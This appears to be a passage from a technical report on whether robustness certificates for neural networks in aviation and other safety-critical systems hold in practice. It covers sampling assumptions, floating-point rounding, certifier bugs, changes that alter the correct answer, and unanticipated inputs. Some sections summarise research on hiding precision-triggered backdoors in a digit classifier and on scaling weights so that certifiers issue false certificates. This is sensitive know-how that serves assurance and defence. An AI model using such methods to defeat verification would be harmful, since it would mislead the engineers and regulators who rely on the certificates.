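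Results also depend on the noise level and the summary metric. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows that no single noise level works well at both small and large radii, and chooses the level separately for each input. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticises a common summary metric, and the radius formula suggests why. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.76σ to its radius, while raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 on a hard one adds only 0.27σ. Developers can therefore raise the average by improving robustness on easy images and neglecting hard ones.

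### The procedures in ISO/IEC 24029-3

The draft standard on statistical methods, which ISO/IEC lists as having reached the close of voting, describes five ways to assess robustness.

| Procedure | What engineers measure | How they decide |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | The loss of performance on disturbed or out-of-domain data | The drop is below a threshold |
| Targeted response | The share of cases in which a known disturbance, such as a typing error, causes an unacceptable response | The failure rate is below a threshold |
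| Separability metrics | An estimate of the smallest perturbation that changes a decision | Only by comparing networks |
| Statistical reliability engineering | The probability of a violation, including rare ones | The probability is below a critical level |
| Curvature analysis | How simple or curved the set of outputs is | Only by comparing networks |

ISO/IEC requires engineers to set and justify any threshold before the assessment but gives no values. Engineers must test each disturbance separately where possible, and then in meaningful combinations. For adversarial robustness, they can measure how often attacks such as PGD succeed within a fixed perturbation size. ISO/IEC acknowledges that statistical reliability methods are not sound.

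The pass rules compare the measured failure rate with a threshold and do not require a confidence limit. Suppose the threshold is 1% and a network passes all 100 tests. It meets the rule, but its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. An assessor should therefore compare the upper confidence limit with the threshold.

Under statistical reliability engineering, ISO/IEC suggests treating low entropy, which means consistently high confidence, as a sign of robustness. However, developers can easily lower the entropy by scaling up the network's scores, without making the network more robust.

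### Whether the samples match operation

The sampling methods assume that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in service. A smoothing certificate for a single input does not need this assumption, but certified accuracy and the low-compute check of Zargarbashi and colleagues depend on it.

Fijalkow and Gupta's experiment with two image generators shows how much the choice of distribution can matter. Their smallest digit classifier labelled 99.79% of the standard test set correctly, about seven percentage points more than for images from the generator trained on altered digits. They estimate that 10,000 samples give a precision of about one percentage point, so the effect of changing the distribution was about seven times the sampling error, and a larger sample would not have reduced it. These figures measure correct labels, but an estimate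 of robustness from the same samples depends on the distribution in the same way.

Blohm and colleagues calculate how a mismatch between the distribution sampled and the distribution in service weakens their guarantee. If Λ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of inputs, the bound rises from η/q to (η + Λ)/(q − Λ). Suppose snow appears in one of every thousand pictures in service but never in the sample. Λ is then at least 0.001, and with the settings used for 989,534 images, the bound rises from 1% to at least 12%. If snow appears in five of every thousand pictures, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The effect is smaller for a confidence level that more inputs reach. For example, at q = 0.4, one snowy picture in a thousand raises the bound from 0.025% to about 0.28%.

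Engineers can reduce this dependence by sampling each condition separately. If they draw 2,995 snowy pictures at random and see no failure, they can bound the failure rate in snow at one in a thousand, however rare snow is. They need to know the frequency of snow only to combine the results into an overall failure rate. The ISO/IEC draft allows engineers to divide the domain this way if they justify the divisions, but this works only for conditions they have identified. The draft also requires developers to collect representative data regularly during operation and check them against the original thresholds. These checks can reveal a mismatch, but only after the system has been operating with it.

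## Whether the proof holds for the program that runs

The second premise in the argument from certificate to safety is that the program on board still has the property that engineers proved for the original network. Most of the proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but the program rounds every number it stores and may add numbers in a different order. A proof about the exact function therefore does not automatically apply to the program. Tests avoid this problem if engineers run them on the installed program.

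### How the order of addition can change a decision

Computers usually store numbers in a floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest. Suppose a version of the alarm network adds three readings, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and raises the alarm when the total exceeds 1.3. The exact total is 1.3, so the alarm should stay off. In double precision, the common 64-bit format, adding 0.4 and 0.1 first gives 0.5, and adding 0.8 then gives 1.3. Adding 0.8 and 0.4 first gives 1.2000000000000002, and adding 0.1 then gives 1.3000000000000003, so the alarm sounds.

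The error is much larger when big numbers cancel. In single precision, the 32-bit format, the next number after 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2. Evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right therefore gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1. Double precision gives 1 in both orders.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses floating-point sums, whose results can depend on the order of addition, to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the exact function, while a practically sound one bounds every output that the deployed program can produce. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware it can also vary from run to run, so a network with fixed weights may return different outputs for the same input.

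### False certificates from rounding

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that rounding can produce false certificates. They took images that a complete verifier had certified and dimmed each one until the certificate only just held. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image with the smallest margin, and randomly changed its pixels by up to 0.0000002 until the program's answer changed. Across 64 images and five implementations of the same network operation, they found false certificates in 82 of 320 cases. Of those 82, 32 came from a fast graphics-processor algorithm with larger rounding errors.

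Jia and Rinard warn that leaving a safety gap guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown that the verifier's error is smaller than the gap. An example of such a gap is proving robustness at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only at 0.09999.

Those false certificates were for specially dimmed images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) reports adversarial examples inside the certified radius of unaltered test images. The attacks exploit rounding in the certifier's calculation, which can make the computed radius too large.

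Szász and colleagues hid harmful behaviour in a digit classifier. They added a neuron that computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose result depends on the precision and order of the additions, and that switches the network to wrong answers when it detects a particular precision or order. One network had an accuracy of 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another, on the same graphics processor and software, scored 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in groups of ten. All ten verifier configurations they tested missed the precision trigger and the hardest order trigger, although none of the eight environments they tried set off that order trigger.

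An attacker who controls the weights built these networks, and the evidence on ordinary networks is more reassuring. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a certifier that uses exact arithmetic. It certifies an input when the input's margin exceeds a Lipschitz bound times the radius. For three normally trained image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the radii researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray attacked every certified test image and found none.

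Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, numbers just below a million are 1/16 apart, so the small differences that determine the class lose most of their precision. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two classifiers produced at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

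For a normally trained 32-bit network, rounding is probably a minor threat compared with the other threats in this report. But a certifier that assumes exact arithmetic gives almost the same results for the normal network and the altered one, so an assessor needs separate evidence that the rounding errors are small.

### Errors in the certifier's code

Ordinary programming errors can do more damage than rounding. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the code that Leino and colleagues released with their globally robust networks.

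To exploit the first, Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no special robustness. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last, which leaves the network's decisions unchanged. The code reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an L2 radius of 1.58 for the resulting network. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so at most about 13% of the 10,000 test images were robust.

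The cause was a precaution against dividing by zero. While estimating each layer's norm, the code repeatedly divided a vector by its length plus 0.000000001. When a layer's weights are tiny, this constant is larger than the vector's length, and the estimated norm shrinks towards zero.

The second flaw was that the code certified an input at every radius if all its scores were equal, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. The third was a rounding problem that made the code compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for weights near 10⁻³⁸ and certify everything.

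These flaws do not show that Leino and colleagues' published results were wrong. On a normally trained digit classifier at a radius of 0.3, their code certified 95.76% of test images, and a formally verified certifier certified 95.74%. The flaws matter most when the weights come from a supplier the assessor has no reason to trust.

### Why power iteration overstates the radius

Even without these errors, power iteration does not guarantee a sound result. It estimates a layer's L2 norm, the most the layer can stretch any vector, by starting with one vector and repeatedly turning it towards the direction of greatest stretch. The layer stretches no vector by more than the norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. If the estimate is too low, dividing a margin by it gives a radius that is too large.

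A layer that multiplies one input by 3 and the other by 1 has a norm of 3. If the margin is 3 and the rest of the network does not enlarge changes, the correct certified radius is 1. Power iteration starting from the vector (1, 1) gives the results on the left of the table.

| Steps | Power iteration: norm | Radius | Gram iteration: norm | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 1.342 | 3.162 | 0.949 |
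| 1 | 2.984 | 1.005 | 3.009 | 0.997 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 1.0001 | 3.0001 | 0.99998 |

If the starting vector were (0, 1), power iteration would stay in that direction and return a norm of 1 and a radius of 3, however many steps it took.

Tobler and colleagues use Gram iteration instead. It starts from the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is never below the norm. Each step multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm, so the method takes one square root for each step at the end. The estimate approaches the norm from above, so the certified radius is never too large.

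### Quantisation and export

Engineers often quantise a network, storing its numbers in a coarser format to save memory and time. This can destroy a robustness property even if accuracy hardly changes. Suppose engineers round the alarm network's inputs to the nearest 0.1. Readings of (0.649, 0.2) and (0.651, 0.2) become (0.6, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2), and the outputs are 1.2 and 1.4. The original network's output changes by at most 0.1 when each input moves by up to 0.05. After quantisation, moving the first input by 0.002 changes the output by 0.2 and switches on the alarm.

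Engineers therefore have to verify the quantised network itself, but quantisation can make the proof more reliable. Jia and Rinard point out that if all the values are multiples of a step larger than the possible rounding errors, the program can round those errors away and compute exactly the function that was verified.

Exporting the network can also introduce differences. Most verifiers read networks in a file format called ONNX, so they check a translation of the trained network. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) notes that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution in a single sentence, without the mathematics. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden et al., 2026) lists possible export mistakes, such as using a different rule for padding the edges of an image. The verifier's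 proof may then be correct for the exported network but not for the trained one.

TorchLean defines the network once, in the proof language Lean, and uses that definition to run the network, analyse it and check certificates. An assessor still has to trust TorchLean's fast GPU routines, which the proofs do not cover.

### Bounding the rounding error

No larger Lipschitz constant can account for rounding, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant K of the exact network and subtracts the rounding errors separately. The certificate requires

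margin − K·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0.

The margin here is the value the deployed program computes. E₁ bounds its rounding error at the input itself, and E₂ bounds the error at any input within ε of it. For the alarm network at (0.8, 0.2), the margin is 0.3 and K is 2, so a certificate at ε = 0.1 holds if E₁ + E₂ is less than 0.1.

The same reasoning applies to global robustness. If rounding changes the output by at most E everywhere in the domain, and the exact network satisfies the condition for ε and δ, then the deployed program satisfies it for ε and δ + 2E.

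Murray's bound holds for any order of addition, which removes much of the difficulty that Szász and colleagues describe. But it assumes that the hardware rounds each operation in the standard way, and the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order of addition. The table shows the share of test inputs certified for 32-bit networks. The last column uses extra measurements from a 64-bit run of the same network before deployment.

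| Task | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.3 | 95.7% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Clothing images | 0.25 | 83.7% | 82.2% | 83.0% |
| Particle-physics data | 0.1 | 82.9% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.1% | 18.9% | 33.0% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 is large because the error bound grows with the size of the input, and a typical CIFAR-10 image, measured as a vector, is about 200 times as long as the radius. A network of the same design for handwritten characters lost only 1.2 percentage points. The method certified nothing for any network in 16-bit arithmetic, so engineers who compress a network that far lose all its certificates. It certified nothing at the usual radii for the deliberately altered networks, and it rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches.

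Other methods that account for rounding lose more verified accuracy or solve fewer problems. When Murray included rounding in a test of DeepPoly, a bound-propagation verifier, its verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though the test undercounted the rounding. Program verifiers can check a network translated into C code, as in Manino, Farias and colleagues' *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025). According to Murray, they solve few of the problems in that paper's benchmark, whose largest network has only 170,000 parameters.

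### Verified code and checkable proofs

A rounding bound is unreliable if the program that computes it has bugs. Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks a proof that the code meets its specification, and used exact fractions throughout. Computing the Lipschitz bounds took 17 minutes for the digit classifier and 19 hours for CIFAR-10, after which certifying each output took about 8 milliseconds. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, and its specification assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic.

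The theory behind Murray's newer certifier covers rounding and has a machine-checked proof. The Python program that applies the theory computes the CIFAR-10 norms in 20 seconds, but it is unverified. Neither certifier yet combines verified code with a guarantee about the rounded network.

Verifiers that search through cases are far more complicated, so proving all their code correct is harder. Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) proved a formal model of one core algorithm in the verifier VERAPAK correct in *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*. Alternatively, the verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program can check. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes such a checker for Marabou, with a formally verified core and no floating-point instability.

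The proofs are very large, and according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), producing them requires switching off some of the verifier's optimisations. The best method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) cut their average size by 37% to 82%, depending on the benchmark, but made verification take 7% to 20% longer. Checking a proof protects against bugs in the verifier, but the proof covers only the version of the network that the verifier read.

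### What EASA's objectives require

Two of EASA's objectives address this premise. Under IMP-06, applicants first have to list the model properties that conversion should preserve. EASA expects that they will need specific methods, such as formal ones, to show that the conversion preserves them. Under IMP-07, applicants should identify differences between the platform used for training and the one used to verify the deployed model, including differences in mathematical libraries, and assess their effects.

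EASA also mentions checking that properties survive conversion by rerunning the same test set and getting the same results. This would catch a conversion that ruins accuracy, but it is weak evidence about robustness. Murray's altered digit classifier lost only 0.07 percentage points of accuracy, yet some of its certificates became false.

| Remedy | Objective it supports | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
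| Bound on rounding error (Murray) | IMP-06; IMP-07 where both platforms round in the standard way | Fewer certificates, and none in 16-bit arithmetic |
| Verifying the quantised network itself | IMP-06 | A new proof for each version |
| One definition for running and verifying (George and colleagues) | IMP-06 | Graphics-processor routines stay unverified |
| Verifier that copies the target's precision and order of addition (Szász and colleagues) | IMP-07 | Needs a deterministic platform, known in full detail |
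| Verified certifier or checkable proofs | Neither alone, but both make the other evidence more trustworthy | Hours of computation, or very large proofs |

IMP-07 does not apply if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the deployed model on the target platform. Tests meet this condition if the applicant runs them on that platform. A proof covers inputs that nobody runs, so the verifier would have to represent the platform's arithmetic exactly. This is realistic for a small network on a processor that always adds in the same order, but much harder on graphics processors. EASA says that its existing hardware guidance does not account for the non-deterministic behaviour of graphics processors and that they will need separate guidance.

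## Whether a stable output is a correct and safe one

The third premise is that the network's outputs on undisturbed inputs are correct and that stable outputs keep the system safe. If engineers replaced the alarm network with one that always outputs 0, the new network would never raise the alarm, yet it would be globally robust at every radius and in every norm because its Lipschitz constant would be 0.

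Stability describes how a network's outputs compare with one another, accuracy describes how they compare with the truth, and safety depends on what happens when the system acts on them. Stability can make an error permanent, as with the certified false alarm in the first section. If the error is a missed hazard, a less stable network might occasionally sound the alarm. Other errors are harmless, such as a false alarm that only makes a pilot look out of the window.

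Certified accuracy takes the right answer into account, but the definitions of global robustness do not mention it at all.

Some certificates do not guarantee a stable class. In *When Certificates Fail*, Bindra (2026) studied networks that infer intended movements from electrical signals measured on the scalp. Attacks with a perturbation size of 0.25 cut one network's accuracy by 25.7%, yet its Lipschitz certificate remained valid for all nine people tested. The certificate only limits how far the network's scores can move, and that limit was too loose to prevent the class from changing. A correctly computed Lipschitz bound always holds, so its validity under attack is not evidence of robustness.

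### Changes that alter the right answer

A robustness certificate is useful only if the correct answer stays the same throughout the perturbation set. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested what happens when it does not. Unlike an ordinary adversarial example, which changes only the network's answer, an invariance-based adversarial example changes the correct answer while the network's stays the same.

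The researchers used handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for the most similar training image of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and used that image to alter the digit within a fixed L∞ radius. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. At a radius of 0.3, 21% of the automated alterations and 26% of the manual ones succeeded. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

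Another team had proved that its network was at least 87% accurate on the test set under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 manual examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A network that always kept the original label would score about the same, because people gave a different label to 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the manual ones. The proof was valid, but the network made most of these errors by keeping the original label, as the proof guaranteed it would for most test digits.

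A radius of 0.4 is extreme, because it can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.4 and lower a white one from 1 to 0.6. At 0.5, any two images can become the same uniform grey, so no network could have certificates for images of two different classes.

Researchers certify much smaller radii for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite a finding that changes of 25 brightness steps out of 255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images. The certificates described earlier cover two to eight steps, so most of them probably avoid this problem.

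Small objects are an exception. Suppose a distant aircraft covers four pixels of a colour image and differs from the sky by 0.2 in each of its 12 colour values. Erasing it changes the image by about 0.69 in the L2 norm. Under a certificate at radius 1, the larger radius in the LipNeXt results, the network would have to give the same answer with and without the aircraft.

Training for robustness can also make a network ignore changes that should alter its output. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits, within a radius of 0.3, so that their correct labels changed. An ordinary network gave the new label for 33% of these images, and a network trained against attacks of that size gave it for none. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but the robust networks still did worse than the ordinary one. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*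 (2023) found no existing method that reduced these errors while preserving ordinary robustness. This evidence comes mainly from one simple set of images, so the size of the effect may differ on other tasks.

### Counterexamples that an expert would accept

The same assumption about the right answer can make a network look worse than it is. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) examined counterexamples from the verifier α,β-CROWN. For one image of a 0, the verifier found a nearby image that the network classified as a 6. The altered image did resemble a 6, so an expert might accept that answer.

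They checked the counterexamples for one digit classifier and one CIFAR-10 classifier by hand, at a radius of 0.03. Their counts imply that an expert would accept the network's answer in 79 of 695 cases for digits (11%, although the paper gives 12.86%) and in 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10 (5.7%).

Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property for the digit classifier, allowing it to give any label that about a third of nine other classifiers had given the original image. The number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000 images. Most images with a debatable counterexample must therefore also have had a genuine one nearby, so accepting an expert's objections would allow few additional images to be certified.

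### What a justified radius requires

Researchers often choose the radius by convention. Afzal and colleagues took theirs from the verification competition. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for small parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour, used radii from earlier verification work or chose them by experiment. Following convention makes results comparable, but it does not connect the radius to any sensor or hazard.

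A justified radius must be at least as large as the disturbances expected in service, and smaller than the smallest change that alters the right answer. Suppose a collision warning is due when another aircraft is less than 500 feet away, and the sensor can be wrong by up to 20 feet. The radius must be at least 20 feet. At a true distance of 540 feet, a radius of 50 feet would be too large, because the network would have to give no warning at 490 feet, where one is due.

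At 510 feet, the sensor error alone can push the reading across the limit, so no radius meets both conditions. Engineers have to decide whether to accept missed warnings or early ones at that distance. If the network warns at every reading below 520 feet, it will never miss an aircraft closer than 500 feet, but some of its warnings will be early.

The example also shows that one radius may not suit every input. Katz and colleagues, who introduced that solver in *Reluplex* (2017), likewise expect engineers to set acceptable thresholds individually for different inputs.

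For images, the upper limit is much harder to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always matches the right answers is as hard as the classification task itself. With such a distance, a program could classify every new image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled example. Engineers can still look for violations by showing people altered images from the proposed perturbation set. If people change their answers, the radius is too large for those images.

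### From an output bound to a safe distance

For a network inside a control loop, the output tolerance also has to come from the system. Wang and colleagues show how in a simulation of one car following another. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image, and a controller uses the estimate to set the rear car's acceleration. The rear car is safe if the distance stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its speed stays between 0.1 and 0.7, in the simulation's units.

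Using the equations of motion, they looked for an invariant set, a set of distances and speeds that the car never leaves once inside it. They found that the car always stays safe if the distance estimate is never wrong by more than 0.14. They then divided the error into two parts:

- The network's error on undisturbed images was at most 0.0730 in their dataset.
- Changing every colour value by up to two brightness steps out of 255 can move the estimate by at most 0.0568. This is the certified global bound.

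The total is 0.1298, just below 0.14. The three figures correspond to accuracy, stability and safety, and the argument needs all of them.

Only the stability figure is a proved bound on the network. The 0.0730 is the largest error in a dataset, and an unseen image could produce a larger one. If the true maximum were above 0.0832, just 14% more than 0.0730, the total would exceed 0.14 and the argument would fail. Wang and colleagues also used simulations to set their limits on the inaccuracy of the equations of motion, and they assumed that the car knows its own speed exactly. Their claim that the system is formally proven safe therefore depends on these measurements and assumptions.

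They also attacked the camera images during more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving. With changes of two brightness steps, the distance error never exceeded 0.14. With five steps it sometimes did, but the car stayed safe. With ten steps, about 17% of the simulations became unsafe. These results agree with the calculation, but the proof about accuracy is still missing.

### ACAS Xu: correct advisories and unsafe encounters

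ACAS Xu shows what can go wrong when no safety argument covers the whole loop. The system advises an unmanned aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. Researchers compressed an early prototype's table of advisories into 45 neural networks.

*Reluplex* checked single advisories from these networks. For all 42 networks tested, the solver proved that the system never reports "clear of conflict" in specified situations where an intruder is directly ahead. It also checked local robustness at five points on one network. Three were robust up to a radius of 0.1, and the other two were robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. The later global robustness proofs by Athavale and colleagues also cover single advisories.

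A collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole sequence. They started from all near mid-air collisions (less than 500 feet apart horizontally, with vertical separation lost) and worked backwards one second at a time to find the situations that could lead to them. To make this manageable, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks at the grid points. When a path led back to a starting point outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet, they replayed the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

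Bak and Tran usually found a near collision within a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving away from the path of an intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path. Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate and exact turns, and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Because no input was disturbed, a certificate of robustness to sensor noise could not have ruled out these encounters.

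Another near collision probably resulted from how the inputs represent direction. An intruder directly behind the aircraft can have a relative angle of either 180 or −180 degrees. When the angle jumped from one value to the other, a few seconds before the near collision, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. The two angles describe the same situation but are at opposite ends of the input range. A robustness property with a small ε does not compare them, so engineers also need to check that physically similar situations have similar inputs.

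Random simulation would have missed many of these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters each. When the aircraft were closing vertically, the batches averaged 0.07 near collisions each, so most had none.

The networks compress an early prototype, so the result does not show that later versions of ACAS Xu are unsafe. Bak and Tran also proved that, under their assumptions, no near collision can occur if the aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and the system rounds its inputs to the grid. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. It does not apply to the original networks, which do not round their inputs.

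### Lyapunov certificates and where they hold

Some controllers must return a system to a target state, such as a chosen altitude, and a Lyapunov function can prove that they do. It assigns every state a number V that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and the proof shows that V falls at every step. In the earlier altitude example, each step adds a correction u to the deviation s, and V can be s². V then falls to a hundredth of its value at every step if u = −0.9·s, but grows by 21% if u = 0.1·s.

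Engineers can combine a neural controller, the equations of motion and the Lyapunov function V into a single function. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how the verifier can then prove that V falls throughout a box of states.

This is not enough, because the system could leave the box in one step from a state near the edge. Engineers keep only the states in the box where V is below a level c, chosen so that V is higher than c at every state outside the box that the system can reach in one step from inside it. Since V never rises, the system cannot leave this set. The set is a certified region of attraction, meaning that every path starting in it leads to the target. The proof does not cover paths that start elsewhere.

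Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, trained controllers for an inverted pendulum and for a vehicle following a circular path. Each system has two state variables, and each controller has only 177 parameters. Their best pendulum design produced a proof in all five training runs, and training and verification took just over four minutes on average. The certified region covered about 23% of the original box. Extending the box without retraining made the certified region about six times larger.

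The proof excludes a small area around the target, where V falls too little for the solver to check reliably, so it does not establish that the pendulum settles exactly at the target.

Larger systems are much harder to verify. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, needed 21 hours to verify a controller for a pole balanced on a cart, a system with four state variables. For a drone model with six, they proved in 58 hours only that the state never leaves one particular set. For a drone with twelve, they simulated more than a million flights, all of which reached the target, but had no proof. A basic aircraft model also needs twelve variables, for position, velocity, orientation and rotation.

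These proofs assume exact equations of motion and a controller that reads the true state, so they do not cover sensor noise. In a related competition benchmark described by Kaulen and colleagues, a small network approximates the drone's equations of motion, so a proof there applies to the approximation. A system can also reach its target by a path that passes through an obstacle, so engineers have to prove separately that it avoids dangerous states.

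### Stability as part of a safety case

Defenders of robustness targets can reply that they offered stability only as one necessary part of a larger safety case. EASA asks for evidence of performance as well as stability, and Bindra recommends reporting certificates alongside other audits.

The car-following study supports a version of this reply. Engineers can compare the network's estimate with the true distance on undisturbed images, but they cannot test every disturbed version of each image. The certified bound covers those versions, and the system's limit of 0.14 determines how much error is acceptable.

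But stability is not strictly necessary. Bak and Tran's proof for fast aircraft uses no robustness property, because it follows the system's actual advisories from one second to the next. A collision-avoidance system also has to switch advisories somewhere, and a sudden switch is safe if both advisories keep the aircraft apart. A safety case needs a limit on the errors that can lead to harm, and a stability bound is one way to obtain it.

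Checking accuracy as well as stability is still not enough to show that a network is safe. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* warns that a wrong advisory could send an aircraft towards an intruder, and its proposed sweep of the domain would record where a network departs from the correct answers. For a network that compresses a table, those answers would naturally come from the table. If following the table leads to a collision, following a network that copies it perfectly will too.

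An assessor can therefore ask which later step of the safety argument uses the certificate's ε and δ. In the car-following study, the dataset error of 0.0730 leaves about 0.067 for the effect of disturbances, so a bound of 0.0568 is small enough but 0.08 would be too large. If no later step uses ε and δ, engineers have no basis for deciding how much robustness is enough. Requiring as much as possible is not a safe default, because a larger radius can reduce accuracy and make the network ignore changes it should respond to.

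## Corner cases and inputs nobody anticipated

The fourth premise is that the declared domain and the perturbation set contain everything the system will encounter. Ice could make this premise false for the alarm network. Suppose both sensors freeze over and keep sending their last readings, (0.5, 0.5), while the hazard grows. Both numbers lie well inside the domain, so the network keeps outputting 1.0 and raises no alarm. The readings don't reveal the fault, because an ordinary situation can produce the same pair.

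### Rare inputs and missing parameters

EASA defines edge and corner cases by their rarity, whereas engineers often describe them as inputs at the extremes of a domain. The table paraphrases EASA's definitions and adds examples for a camera used to detect runways.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | One ODD parameter has a value that occurs rarely | The sun is just above the horizon |
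| Corner case | At least two ODD parameters have values that occur rarely | The sun is just above the horizon and snow is falling |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner case outside the intended function, and so outside the ODD | The same, for a system not meant to work in snow |
| Singular point | A point where a mathematical object is undefined or stops being well behaved | A heading that jumps from 359 to 0 degrees |
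| Outlier | At least one ODD parameter is outside its range | Visibility is below the declared minimum |
| Out-of-distribution (OOD) data | Data from a different distribution than the training data | The pictures come from a new type of camera |
| Novelty | Data inside the ODD as written, which a missing parameter would have placed outside | Volcanic ash covers the runway, and the ODD has no parameter for ash |

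A rare value need not be extreme. If a helicopter nearly always flies with one person or five people aboard, a flight with three is an edge case in the middle of the range. The definition of a corner case, read literally, also excludes some rare combinations. Low sun and a wet runway may each be common at an airport but rarely occur together, because rain clouds usually hide the sun. This combination does not count as a corner case because neither value is rare on its own.

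Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs can lie inside the operational design domain (ODD). If the ODD allows snow but the training set contains none, a snowy picture is OOD and the network still has to handle it. Singular points can be ordinary inputs. For example, the alarm network has one wherever x1 equals x2, because its second ReLU switches on there.

Novelties are the hardest to handle, because the mistake is in the ODD itself. EASA asks subject matter experts to review whether the list of parameters is complete, and objective DM-08 calls for reassessing the ODD after development. EASA also concedes that "it is impossible to codify all possible sets of backgrounds on images". Its definition of robustness covers "all foreseeable conditions", which is narrower than the "any circumstances" in the ISO/IEC draft.

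### What the guarantees cover

A local certificate covers only the perturbation set around one input, so an engineer who certifies 10,000 clear pictures of runways has no guarantee for the first snowy one. A system with a Lipschitz bound can compute a certificate for the snowy picture when it arrives, but the certificate guarantees only that very similar pictures get the same answer.

A global certificate covers every point of its formal domain, including edge cases, corner cases and unanticipated inputs whose values fall within it. But it only compares the network's outputs with one another, not with the correct answers. The logistic classifier used earlier puts every positive x in class 0. Suppose the sensor malfunctions above 6, so that readings there actually belong to class 1. At x = 8 the classifier still chooses class 0, with a confidence of 99.97%. The nearest input it assigns to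 class 1 is 8 away, so both confidence conditions hold around x = 8 for ε = 1.5, even though the answer is wrong. An abstaining classifier would accept this input too, because it abstains only near a decision boundary.

Sampling guarantees allow failures that are rare in the sampled distribution. As calculated earlier, 2,995 random draws without a failure support a claimed failure rate of at most one in a thousand. A condition that occurs in one of every 10,000 inputs has a 74% chance of being absent from such a sample, so the network could fail every time the condition occurs and still pass. A condition that never occurs in the sampling distribution cannot affect the result.

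### Why fog is not a small perturbation

A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with a uniform grey. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the grey is 0.8 and the fog replaces half of the light. Dark asphalt at 0.1 becomes 0.45, and a white runway marking at 0.9 becomes 0.85. The fog halves the contrast between them, from 0.8 to 0.4, and a pilot could still see the marking. Yet the asphalt has changed by 0.35, or 89 of 255 brightness steps.

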